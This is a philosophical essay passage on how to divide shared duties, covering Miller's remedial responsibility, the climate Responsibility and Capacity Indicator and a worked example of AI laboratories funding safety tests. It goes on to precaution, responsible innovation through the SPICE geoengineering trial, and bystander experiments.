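The political philosopher David Miller uses the term "remedial responsibility" for a special obligation to put a bad situation right. Brooks quotes him as holding that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so people must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. Dzah lists six connections that Miller's theory takes into account in choosing that person or group, and Collins (2016) defines each briefly in *Distributing States' Duties*. An invented case shows how they differ. A chemical leaks from a factory's tank into a river and makes the people of a village ill.

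- Causal responsibility: a lorry driver had a sudden heart attack and hit the tank. He contributed to the leak, but only as a cause.
- Outcome responsibility: the factory's owner chose to store the chemical there and took every precaution she knew of. The leak is a result of her decision, even if she isn't to blame.
- Moral responsibility: an inspector took a bribe to overlook rust on the tank. He is to blame.
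- Capacity: a water company nearby has the equipment to clean the river.
- Benefit: a shop is making a large profit by selling bottled water to the villagers.
- Community: the next village belongs to the same municipality and has always shared its services.

Dzah reads Miller as giving all six equal weight. That would favour backward-looking considerations, because three of the six concern how the situation came about, and someone who is to blame will often count under all three. But without weights, the list shows who might have to clean the river but not how much each person should do. Young's four guides have the same limitation.

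*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes Miller's observation that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would be. The most effective helper may not be the one who would find it least burdensome. A small laboratory might have the best safety testers but the least money, in which case it would make sense for its staff to do the tests and for richer laboratories to pay them.

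### Five principles for AI

Miller's connections are easiest to apply once something has gone wrong. The philosopher Erik Persson and the political scientist Maria Hedlund consider responsibility for steering the future development of AI. They draw on the climate change debate for five principles, which base responsibility on effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability.

A shared duty can be divided by effectiveness, which means giving the task to whoever will achieve the most. For AI, this probably means large companies, powerful governments and influential international organisations more than most individuals. Persson and Hedlund value effectiveness only as a means to other ends. They add that even an efficient division will fail in practice if the people who have to carry it out find it grossly unfair.

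Equality can mean giving everyone an equal share of the responsibility, or choosing whichever division will spread the benefits and risks of AI most equally. Persson and Hedlund think fully equal shares are unrealistic because people differ so much in knowledge, money and power. But they expect involving more kinds of people in decisions would help spread the benefits and risks more evenly.

Under the principle of desert, people who cause harm are usually responsible for repairing it. Persson and Hedlund adapt this principle to harms that haven't happened yet by asking who is creating the risks. A company that builds a dangerous system then has a larger share of the duty before the system has hurt anyone. This is close to Kahn's precautionary duty, but it also allows companies that create more risk to have larger shares than others.

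Persson and Hedlund interpret need as vulnerability to the effects of AI. In climate ethics, need is usually a reason to ask less of someone, so a poor country pays less towards cutting emissions. They are wary of applying this reasoning to AI, because relieving vulnerable people of responsibility could become an excuse for leaving them out of decisions.

Ability limits the other four principles, because nobody can be responsible for doing something they can't do. But people can acquire abilities. If there is a good reason for a group to take on more responsibility, Persson and Hedlund think others may have to help it gain the knowledge or resources it lacks.

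They also argue that whoever assigns a responsibility must grant the influence needed to fulfil it. For example, it would be irrational and unfair for an organisation's annual meeting to make the board responsible for finances but forbid it to make financial decisions. Responsibility is therefore partly a benefit, because influence comes with it. Giving more responsibility to groups that now have little say would strengthen them, but dividing it according to ability or the risk each party creates could give more power to companies that already have a great deal.

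This argument is convincing when someone is responsible for an outcome, because van de Poel and Sand also require that the person be able to monitor and intervene. It is much weaker for a duty to pay. A laboratory that creates half the risk may owe half the cost of testing, but if it also had half the votes on what to test, it could steer the testers away from its own products. It would be better for laboratories to pay in proportion to the risk they create and for people who don't work for them to make the decisions.

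### An index for sharing climate costs

Lists of principles don't produce a bill. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, published a formula in 2008 that does. It combines two of the considerations above, how much a country has contributed to climate change and how much it can afford to pay. The Responsibility and Capacity Indicator, or RCI, is

RCI = *a*R + *b*C

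where R is a country's share of the world's responsibility, C is its share of the world's capacity, and the weights *a* and *b* add up to 1. Baer and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

They measure capacity by income, but ignore the first $7,500 of each person's annual income, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. They chose this threshold, a quarter above their estimate of a global poverty line, so that people who are still escaping poverty don't have to pay. They measure responsibility by the carbon dioxide a country has emitted from fossil fuels since 1990, excluding emissions from consumption below the same threshold. They start in 1990 because people who emitted carbon dioxide earlier usually didn't know it was harmful, but they accept that one could defend an earlier date.

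The threshold applies to individuals, so inequality within a country affects its share. Baer and colleagues imagine two countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland, everyone earns $5,000. In Unfairland, 99% of people earn $1,000 and the other 1% earn $401,000. Fairland has no capacity because nobody earns more than the threshold. In Unfairland, 10,000 people each earn $393,500 above the threshold, so its capacity is about $3.9 billion.

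For 2010, Baer and colleagues calculated that the United States had 36.4% of the world's responsibility and 29.7% of its capacity. Its RCI was therefore

0.5 × 36.4% + 0.5 × 29.7% ≈ 33.1%

although it had only 4.5% of the world's population. China's RCI was 5.5% and India's was 0.5%. They expected China's to nearly triple by 2030 as more of its people passed the threshold.

The weights matter a great deal to whoever has to pay. Suppose countries had to contribute to a fund of $1 trillion according to their shares in 2010:

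| Basis of the shares | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility only | $364 billion | $226 billion |
| Capacity only | $297 billion | $288 billion |
| Equal weights | $331 billion | $257 billion |

The United States would do better if the rule considered only capacity, and the European Union if it considered only responsibility. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, expects negotiators to favour the fairness principles that suit their own countries. He still thinks arguing about principles is worthwhile, because no country can present "we do nothing, but everyone else does something" as a principle of fairness.

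Miller rejects the approach of Baer and colleagues, which he sees as an attempt to reduce inequality between countries under the guise of tackling climate change. He would exempt countries where poverty is endemic, consider asking less of those only just above the poverty line, and ask all the others to bear the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth. Suppose that cost is $500. Someone with an income of $50,000 then loses 1% of it, while someone with $10,000 loses 5%. Miller replies that the costs are quite modest cuts in future growth, and that above a certain level a country's average income has little to do with how happy its people are. His reply is reasonable if the total cost is small, but less convincing as the cost grows.

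The index is still used as a benchmark, though not as a binding rule. The Stockholm Environment Institute last updated its *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, an online tool based on the same approach, in March 2025. Users choose how to interpret responsibility and capacity, and the institute doesn't present any one result as correct. The Climate Equity Reference Project uses the approach to compare countries' offers in climate negotiations with their fair shares.

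Other formulas use similar information but give different answers. The Center for Global Development's *Climate Finance Fair Shares Revisited* describes one that multiplies a country's emissions and income, whereas the RCI averages the country's shares of each. A rich country with no emissions would pay nothing under the first formula but half of its capacity share under the RCI. The Center for Global Development's *Who Should Pay?* concludes that the United States should bear at least 40% of the burden of climate finance. So people who agree that past emissions and wealth both matter can still disagree over many billions of dollars.

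### Five laboratories and one bill

Suppose that the five laboratories agree to fund 100 units of safety testing before anyone releases the technology. Call them A to E, from the largest to the smallest. Their annual budgets are 400, 250, 200, 100 and 50 units, and an outside body has estimated how much of the risk each of them creates. Four distribution rules would give the following shares:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
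|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| By ability | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| By risk created | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Half by ability, half by risk | 45 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 5 |

All four rules fund the same tests. Equal shares are the simplest, but they would take 40% of E's budget and only 5% of A's. The ability rule takes 10% of each laboratory's budget, whether the laboratory is careful or reckless, whereas the risk rule gives each laboratory a reason to make its product safer. However, the risk rule depends on the outside body's estimates, which the laboratories will dispute. The mixed rule, which is the RCI formula with equal weights, reduces the effect of a mistake in either measurement.

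If each laboratory voted for whatever cost it least, the risk rule would win, beating equal shares by three votes to one, with B indifferent, and each of the other two rules by two votes to one, with D and E indifferent. A would lose every time, which would give it the strongest reason to withdraw. Losing doesn't make the risk rule unfair to A, which creates half of the risk. A vote therefore can't replace an argument for the rule, and finding a procedure that the laboratories would accept is a further problem.

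### When the largest laboratory doesn't pay

Suppose the laboratories choose the ability rule and A then refuses to pay its 40 units. The other four have promised 60 between them. If they cover the whole bill and keep the same proportions, each has to pay two-thirds more than it agreed to. The burden grows quickly if others follow A's example:

| Who refuses | B pays | C pays | D pays | E pays | Part of each payer's budget |
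|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10% |
| A | 41.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 16.7% |
| A and B | 0 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 28.6% |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7% |

In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) examines cases in which people could have divided a responsibility fairly but some shirk their part. In his 2008 lectures on climate change, he considered three options for the others: doing less than they agreed, doing more to make up the difference, or keeping to their original shares.

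He rejects doing less, partly because it could start a race to the bottom. If A contributes nothing, the laboratories together contribute 60% of what they owe. If the other four decide it is fair to match this average, each contributes 60% of its original share. Their total is then 36 units, so the average falls to 36%. Matching that new average would reduce their total to 21.6 units, and repeating the process would bring it towards zero.

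Miller also rejects doing more than a fair share, except perhaps when a disaster is close. He thinks it unfair to ask this of anyone because others won't do their share, and warns that it would encourage others to do even less. L. Jonathan Cohen raised a similar worry about famine relief. Someone tempted to give nothing could reason that people with "tenderer consciences" would make up the difference. In the example, A saves 40 units if it is confident that the others will pay.

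So Miller concludes that each country should do what the fair agreement requires, no less and usually no more. In the case of emissions, he also argues that a country that meets its target can say its remaining emissions do no harm, because the climate would be safe if every country did the same. The harm comes only from the excess emissions of the countries that miss their targets.

The laboratories can't use this defence so easily. If B contributes its 25 units and then releases a product that has had only 60% of the planned tests, the product may still be dangerous. B has contributed its fair share, but it also has a duty not to impose a serious risk on other people, and A's refusal doesn't reduce that duty.

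The usual counterexample to Miller's position is a rescue. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss Peter Singer's case of ten children drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult ought to save one child, but nine walk away. It seems clear that the remaining adult should save all ten children if she can, just as she should if a fallen tree had blocked the other adults' way. Miller answers that people who walk away differ from a fallen tree because they are still responsible for the children they abandoned. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that people don't normally refuse to help a victim just because someone else is responsible for the harm. They also report that Miller accepts a humanitarian obligation to help in such cases but denies that it is a duty of justice.

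Liam Murphy defends fair shares in another way. He argues that a duty to help belongs to everyone in a position to help, and that each person owes only a fair share of what the group owes, even if others fail to help. He allows that some emergencies may be exceptions. Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest dividing the duty again whenever circumstances change. If five of the ten adults leave, each of the remaining five should save two children. Otherwise one has to choose when to fix the shares, which is hard if the adults arrive one after another. Shares also have to change when there is less to do. If one adult quickly saves all ten children, the others no longer have a duty to save any.

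This is a good objection to fixed shares, but repeated division needs a limit. In the table, D and E would eventually have to spend two-thirds of their budgets because three richer laboratories refused to pay. *The limits of nonideal duties* partly defends Murphy's approach on the ground that arguments for making up the difference tend to leave out how much we can ask of people who have already done their part.

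The political philosopher Anja Karnein separates what people owe to those who need help from what they owe to each other, two questions that the dispute tends to combine. The remaining adult owes it to the children to save them, even though it is unfair that she must do it alone. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with Karnein that this unfairness doesn't weaken the duty to help. It counts against the people who left, for instance in deciding how much compensation they owe. Finley contrasts this with Joe Horton's view that the unfairness becomes a stronger objection the more someone has to do.

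Finley argues that people who don't contribute commit two wrongs, one against those they fail to rescue and another against those who have to do their work. He compares this to the rescue of migrants in the Mediterranean. In 2013, a ship carrying about 500 people from Libya sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 died. Italy started a naval search and rescue programme that saved some 200,000 people in about a year, then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Critics faulted the operation that replaced Italy's programme for concentrating on border control. On Finley's view, Italy could have both a duty to rescue people and a fair complaint against the countries that left it to do so.

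He also answers Cohen's worry by distinguishing two meanings of "expect". The other laboratories may *predict* that A will pay nothing, which can increase what they have to do. But they can still *require* A to pay 40 units, so their generosity doesn't release A from its duty. This settles who is at fault, but Finley accepts that it may not remove the temptation.

That seems the best way to treat the testing fund. The four laboratories should pay for the missing tests if they can do so at a reasonable cost, and A should owe them the extra amounts (16.7, 13.3, 6.7 and 3.3 units). They need some way to collect the debt, or A will still gain by refusing. Miller suggests that countries that comply with a climate agreement could make trade deals depend on others' compliance. Laboratories could similarly refuse to share computing facilities with A. Withholding the test results from A would be a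 bad penalty if the results revealed a danger in A's own product.

A shortfall can be divided by a different rule from the original bill. If the laboratories had chosen the risk rule and A had refused to pay its 50 units, applying the same rule again would double everyone else's payment. But the other four didn't create A's part of the risk, so risk is a poor reason for charging them for it. Collins discusses a similar problem in sharing the costs of a state's duties, and proposes dividing a shortfall according to other connections, such as benefit or capacity.

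There is also disagreement about whether people may be forced to take up the shares of those who default. Stemplowska argues that people have a duty to do more than their fair share of solving a collective problem when others fail to do theirs, and that this duty is always enforceable. If A is abroad, a government that can tax only the other four could then make them pay for all 100 units. On Miller's view, this would be hard to justify as a requirement of justice unless disaster was close. The question is harder still when whoever applies the force has also defaulted. Kugelberg and Stemplowska consider states that refuse to admit refugees but have the power to make other states admit them. Such states may wrong the ones they coerce, but the coerced states still have their own duties to the refugees, so it isn't clear that they are permitted to resist.

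How much the missing money matters depends on what it would have bought. If each unit pays for a separate test, 60 units still buy 60 tests, but if the laboratories need a single facility that costs 100 units, 60 units buy nothing, and the four have a much stronger reason to find the rest. Unlike the adult at the pond, they can also keep to their original shares and hold back their own products until somebody pays for the remaining tests. That would protect the public from the products of B, C, D and E, but A could still release one that nobody had tested.

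## What can be owed when harms cannot yet be foreseen?

A testing fund is useful only if somebody knows what to test for. The five laboratories could all pay their shares, run every test and still release a product that causes a harm nobody had thought of. It is hard to say they were responsible for preventing it, because nobody can meet van de Poel and Sand's conditions of knowledge and control for an unimagined harm.

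Waiting for more knowledge creates a different problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects well enough to know what to change. Later they can see the effects, but by then the technology is entrenched and the effects are harder to put right, as *Just a Cog in the Machine?* explains in discussing nanotechnology researchers. One of Collingridge's examples was an early twentieth-century British Royal Commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood how traffic would affect cities, they had rebuilt many of them around cars.

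Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma, so he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives available. For example, a city that has kept its tram lines can reduce traffic more cheaply than one that has torn them up. His advice is good for correctable harms but less useful for a technology whose first serious accident would be irreversible.

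### The worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas was mainly concerned with irreversible harms. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics could concentrate on people living at the same time and in the same place, because human actions had little effect beyond them. Modern technology lets people damage the whole biosphere or even end human life. Jonas thought this power makes people responsible for whatever now depends on it, including future people, who can't bargain with the present generation. His model was a newborn child, who has made no agreement with its parents and can offer them nothing, but whose helplessness obliges them to care for it.

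Jonas also noticed that the power to act grows faster than the ability to predict the results. He therefore regarded seeking knowledge of long-term effects as a duty, and proposed a rule for cases where that knowledge runs out. When the stakes are this high and forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He had three reasons:

- Evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction.
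- Technological developments gather momentum, so people have more freedom at the first step than at later ones.
- Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, although people may sometimes take chances with what is their own.

One objection to precaution is that inaction carries risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, carries risks either way. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might disrupt the monsoon, but without it people might suffer worse warming. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), the Cambridge engineer Hugh Hunt objected to delaying research. He expected geoengineering to be so cheap that someone would eventually do it, with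 or without an international agreement. If nobody had studied it beforehand, governments would be managing a crisis.

Jonas's partial answer was that people may risk everything to avert the worst evil, but never to achieve the greatest good. This rules out risking humanity's survival for higher living standards. But his rule doesn't determine whether to act when both action and inaction might end in catastrophe.

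Jonas meant the rule for threats to humanity as a whole, and applying it more widely would mean giving up substantial benefits. Suppose a technology would save 1,000 lives a year for 20 years but might cause one irreversible accident that kills 300,000 people. A two-year test would show for certain whether the accident will happen. The table gives expected lives saved minus expected deaths.

| Chance of the accident | Release now | Never release | Test, then release if safe |
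|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18,500 | 0 | 17,910 |
| 1% | 17,000 | 0 | 17,820 |
| 10% | −10,000 | 0 | 16,200 |

Never releasing the technology is better than releasing it now only if the chance of the accident is above about 6.7%, but testing it first is better once the chance is above about 0.7%. So a suspicion far too weak to justify a ban can still justify an investigation. Real tests miss things, and a test that detected the danger only half the time would be worth the delay only if the chance of the accident were above about 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that somebody has already thought of the accident and can estimate its probability.

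Some philosophers still think Jonas is a good starting point. *Responsibility the first virtue of innovation* defends a critical return to some of his basic ideas, then adds Hegel's *Sittlichkeit*, a morality embodied in a society's actual practices. The addition is useful because individual researchers who take Jonas seriously still need laboratories and funders that will let them investigate.

### Duties to find out

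Philosophers usually treat control as a precondition of responsibility. For van de Poel and Sand, responsibility can sometimes come first, as when the resident takes responsibility for her street before she controls it. She then has a further obligation to acquire that control. They compare this to making a promise, which also creates new obligations that may conflict with existing ones.

Gaining control can also create new responsibilities. If the resident wins a seat on the city council, she becomes responsible for much more than her street. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that one could see geoengineering research as humanity's attempt to gain the control it needs to take responsibility for the climate, but they warn that it might introduce new and unacceptable risks that nobody can control. So the obligation to increase one's control has limits, and sometimes the responsible choice is not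 to develop a power.

Their argument helps to explain what the five laboratories can owe before anyone can identify a harm. A laboratory's director can check that a process is looking for unknown harms, even though she can't check that it is preventing them. She can fund tests, invite outsiders to look for faults, monitor the product after its release and make sure that she can still withdraw it. She controls all of this now, so luck doesn't decide whether she has met her responsibility, as with the director of the bus company.

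In *Responsible Innovation*, Grunwald (2011) makes responsibility depend on the quality of the available knowledge. We may know what will happen, how likely it is, or only that it is possible, and our duties can change accordingly. For example, a laboratory that knows its product is poisonous shouldn't release it, but if the laboratory knows only that poisoning is possible, its main duties are to find out more and to proceed in a way that it can reverse.

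Ignorance of a danger is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out about it, but in a group such as a laboratory it may be unclear who that was. Säde Hormio argues in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* (2018) that an organisation's design can by itself keep its members ignorant, because knowledge is unevenly spread among them. For example, if one person knew what was in the material of the fire brigade's new outfits and another knew what was in the washing powder, neither could have seen the danger alone. On Hormio's view, the fault can lie in how the organisation arranged its work, even if every member meant well. The organisation then has a duty to make sure that somebody puts the two pieces of information together.

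The five laboratories have no common management that could do this. Schwenkenbecher considers such groups in *How We Fail to Know* (2022), and argues that people's duties concerning knowledge extend to what others know and believe, and that people can hold these duties jointly when no individual could produce the knowledge alone. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of trials and each laboratory runs 40 trials. Each laboratory has only a 33% chance of seeing the fault, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will see it. If the laboratories keep their failures secret, one that sees the fault may fix its own product while others release theirs with the fault.

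This gives the laboratories a reason to agree to share failures before any of them has one. Publishing every failure could be dangerous if some failures show how to cause harm deliberately, but the laboratories could report those to a trusted body instead.

### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned duties of this kind into a method for research funders and scientists. Their paper *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) has four parts:

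- Anticipation: researchers ask what might happen if the work succeeds, including effects they don't intend.
- Reflexivity: researchers and the institutions that fund them examine their own assumptions, motives and ignorance.
- Inclusion: members of the public and others with a stake in the research discuss its purposes as well as its risks.
- Responsiveness: researchers and funders can change the direction of the work, or stop it, because of what they learn.

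*Turning the tide or surfing the wave?* contrasts responsible innovation with earlier approaches that aimed to punish, compensate for or prevent harm. Responsible innovation also aims to steer research towards what society needs, and doesn't reduce responsibility to prediction and control. European policymakers took it up quickly. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that after an expert meeting that Owen attended, the European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise European research around the idea.

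Sceptics doubt that consulting the public makes harms easier to foresee. *Once the rockets are up, who should care where they come down?* points out that Max Weber and John Dewey held people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, but few consequences of innovation are foreseeable. Its example is biofuels, which almost everyone once welcomed as a sustainable source of energy and which critics later blamed for direct and indirect harms.

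The sceptics are right about anticipation, but responsiveness depends less on foresight. A government that can withdraw a biofuel subsidy next year doesn't need as good a forecast as one that has guaranteed the subsidy for twenty years, because it can correct a mistake sooner.

### The balloon that never flew

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's main test case was a British geoengineering project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its researchers studied whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. According to Cressey's *Canceled*, the project grew out of a 2010 "sandpit", a workshop where researchers devise proposals while mentors act as referees. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, gave it £1.6 million.

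The team did most of its work at desks and in laboratories, but it also planned a field trial to test how a balloon and its tether behaved in the wind. The balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, through which the team would pump about 150 litres of water. The equipment was a one-twentieth scale model of a system that might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere.

The funders made the trial conditional on a "stage-gate", a review that the project had to pass before they would release the money for the next stage. Owen helped to design it, and Macnaghten chaired the independent panel. The panel considered five criteria:

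1. The team had identified the trial's risks, could manage them, and had shown that they were acceptable.
2. The trial complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had plans to communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team had described possible future applications and impacts, and had arranged to review them as new information appeared.
5. The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought of those applications and impacts.

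When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on the first two criteria and asked for more work on the other three, which concerned what the trial might lead to. An ordinary safety review would probably have approved the balloon flight, since two baths of water were very unlikely to hurt anyone. In September the funders postponed the trial, and environmental groups protested that the public had not been consulted enough.

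Public opinion was more favourable to the trial than the protests suggested. When Nick Pidgeon and colleagues (2013) discussed SPICE with members of the public, very few were fully comfortable with spraying particles into the stratosphere, but nearly all were willing to consider letting the trial go ahead as research.

In May 2012 the team called off the trial. Matt Watson, the project's leader, gave three reasons in his statement to the Science Media Centre. First, there was no international agreement on governing such research, and he personally thought that even a harmless trial of the technology was somewhat premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, there was a patent application for the delivery technology, which most of the team hadn't known about. Third, discussing these questions would take time, and the trial's results would become less useful as the project neared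 its end, so another postponement would in effect be a cancellation.

Hunt and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit, applied for the patent before anyone proposed SPICE. Watson said that the team learned the details only a year into the project, and called it a potentially significant conflict of interest. Davidson told Cressey that the funder had known he might have intellectual property, and that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. Another mentor, Tim Kruger, knew of Davidson's commercial interests but not of the application, and was unhappy to learn of it. Nobody accused Hunt or Davidson of acting improperly. Hunt said that engineers routinely apply for patents, and that any income would go to a trust fund for climate change charities.

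Hunt emphasized the funder's delay more. He said in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that the EPSRC still hadn't given permission and "we've decided we've had enough of waiting." Peter Cox, who had directed the sandpit, thought the uncleared stage-gate was reason enough to postpone the trial, even without the patent. These accounts are compatible, since the review held up the trial, the delay made the trial less valuable, and the patent gave the team another reason not to fight for it.

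SPICE is good evidence that a funder can put responsiveness into practice. The EPSRC controlled the money and attached conditions to it while the technology was still a hose and a balloon. Stopping the field test disrupted little, because the modelling and laboratory work continued and Hunt's group tested kites instead. A programme with a fleet of aircraft and thousands of employees would have been much harder to stop.

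It is weaker evidence that the four-part framework leads to good decisions. Its originators helped to run the review, and nobody can know what would have followed if the balloon had flown. The panel also never rejected the trial. The trial lapsed because the review took longer than the project could wait, so people who wanted to stop it needed only delay. If researchers have a duty to investigate before they act, reviewers plausibly have a duty to reach a decision by a stated date. Hunt's warning about an unprepared world makes that duty more pressing. (Scientists' wider attempts to halt research together raise further questions.)

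### Who looks ahead in a research group?

The SPICE review gave a particular team and panel the task of looking ahead. Most research groups have no such arrangement. In *Who ought to look towards the horizon?*, the philosopher Politi studied PINpOINT, a research group whose funder explicitly required responsible innovation. The three-year project in Oslo aimed to find the best drugs for individual patients with certain blood cancers and to develop an AI tool to predict how patients would respond. Politi observed the group from September 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 13 members, from a master's student to the principal investigators who led it.

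Seven of the 13 interviewees said, without being asked about ethics, that they wanted their work to benefit society. Eight spoke confidently about the effects their results would have on other research, and knew what they had to do to bring them about. Eight also mentioned effects outside science, but most could only hope for them. One senior researcher said she hoped cancer patients would benefit "at some point". Several thought this depended on clinicians trusting the tool, or on politicians and the health service finding the money, and they didn't always see helping with this as their job.

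The three principal investigators thought more about such matters. The one Politi calls Matthew planned follow-up projects and considered how hospitals might use the results. Luke expected other treatments to overtake the project's approach in ten to thirty years, and defended the work as a way to help patients until then. But he didn't see talking to the public as part of his job. Mark cared deeply about the ethics of science, but believed scientists should supply data and let policymakers decide what to do.

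When Politi asked junior and mid-level researchers why they didn't think more about social implications, some said that they weren't qualified and that their leaders were better suited to it. Nobody had planned this division of labour. Politi accepts that a group may give special duties to a few members, as a beach has lifeguards, but he objects to leaving it to chance. Senior scientists may know more without being more responsible, and junior ones may conclude that their concerns don't count. Institutions encourage this division, since leaders have to write impact statements to win grants, while junior researchers get little credit for anything except results. Yet the funder's intensive courses in responsible innovation were for graduate students and junior researchers, who had the least influence over the project.

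Interviews with thirteen people in one cancer project can't show how scientists in general divide this work. The project's leaders suggested whom to interview, and the sample included none of the hospital clinicians the others were relying on to put the results into practice. Politi's questions also prompted some reflection, and one senior researcher began to consider changing her protocol while answering them. That makes his findings harder to interpret, but it also suggests that a few well-chosen questions can change how researchers think about their work.

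His findings fit Hormio's account of ignorance in organisations. The people who run the experiments are likely to notice an anomaly first, while the leaders are likely to understand what it might mean outside the laboratory. A group that wants to detect unexpected harms should therefore assign someone to look for them and give everyone else a reason to report what they see.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

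Politi cites the philosophers Alfred Nordmann and Martin Carrier, who argue that asking people to look ahead is asking for the impossible. They say nobody can know how science and technology will develop, partly because technologies change the world in which people will use them. Defenders of anticipation reply that it means considering possible futures rather than predicting the actual one. But researchers can't prepare for every possible future, so they need some limit on which ones to consider.

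Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes limiting anticipation to the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Within that range, Lazar would ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks without supervision would enter an economy dominated by a few large technology companies. He expects this to encourage further concentration of power, but he doesn't consider that outcome inevitable, since people can design agents and markets differently.

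Lazar developed this method partly in response to bad predictions. Early critics of the internet expected algorithms to trap people in echo chambers, and later critics expected targeted advertising to control them. In his view, both groups inferred too much from what the technology could do and paid too little attention to how people would use it. As an example of success, he cites research on biased machine learning, arguing that researchers exposed the problem early and so reduced the harm. This is plausible but hard to prove, because when prevention succeeds there is little harm to measure.

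He thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile when a technology is advancing rapidly, can move quickly from discovery to widespread use, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. AI meets these conditions, though he acknowledges disagreement about the speed of deployment. In 2025 he considered it an open question whether unreliability would stall agents for years. By December 2026 they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so at least that possibility no longer needs much planning.

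The harder case is transformative AI, which Lazar defines as AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He thinks it is probably within the horizon if it develops from systems like today's and arrives in a world much like today's. These two conditions may conflict. If AI improves gradually, the strongest systems may resemble their predecessors, but society will have had time to change. Society will be more familiar if they arrive suddenly, but people will have less time to use what they know about it.

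Lazar's practical suggestion depends less on how this turns out. He wants people to prepare procedures that they can adapt at short notice. Waiting for evidence before deciding is reasonable when a technology spreads slowly, but a company can send a new AI model to billions of people in a software update. It can withdraw a faulty model from its own services just as quickly, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

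## Do people act on shared duties when tested?

Many of the duties described so far require people to act when someone else could act instead, or when their effort is wasted unless others join in. Psychologists have tested what people do when any one of several bystanders could help. Other researchers have used games played for money to test what groups do when success depends on several people contributing. Researchers have also asked AI developers who is responsible for preventing harm.

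### When anyone could help

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Later researchers questioned that account, but it led the social psychologists Darley and Latané to stage an emergency for their 1968 paper, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They recruited 72 students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and fell silent.

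Some students believed they alone could hear him, while others thought one or four more people were listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice stopped | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
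| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for listeners who decide independently. If each of *n* listeners has a probability *P* of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)*ⁿ*. By the time the voice stopped, the man was about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, but he would have waited longer. After 45 seconds, the chance that he had been helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

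Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Someone who is alone knows that any help must come from her, whereas five people share the task and the potential blame, and each can suppose that another has already acted. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent, since their hands trembled and they asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Björnsson derives a group's duties from what its members would do if they cared enough, but this experiment suggests that concern alone doesn't make people act promptly. The students also said the other listeners hadn't affected their behaviour, which the reporting rates contradict.

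Later experiments mostly found the same effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The reduction was smaller when people perceived the emergency as dangerous or when an attacker was present, perhaps because danger makes it obvious that someone needs help. It was also smaller when the bystanders knew one another.

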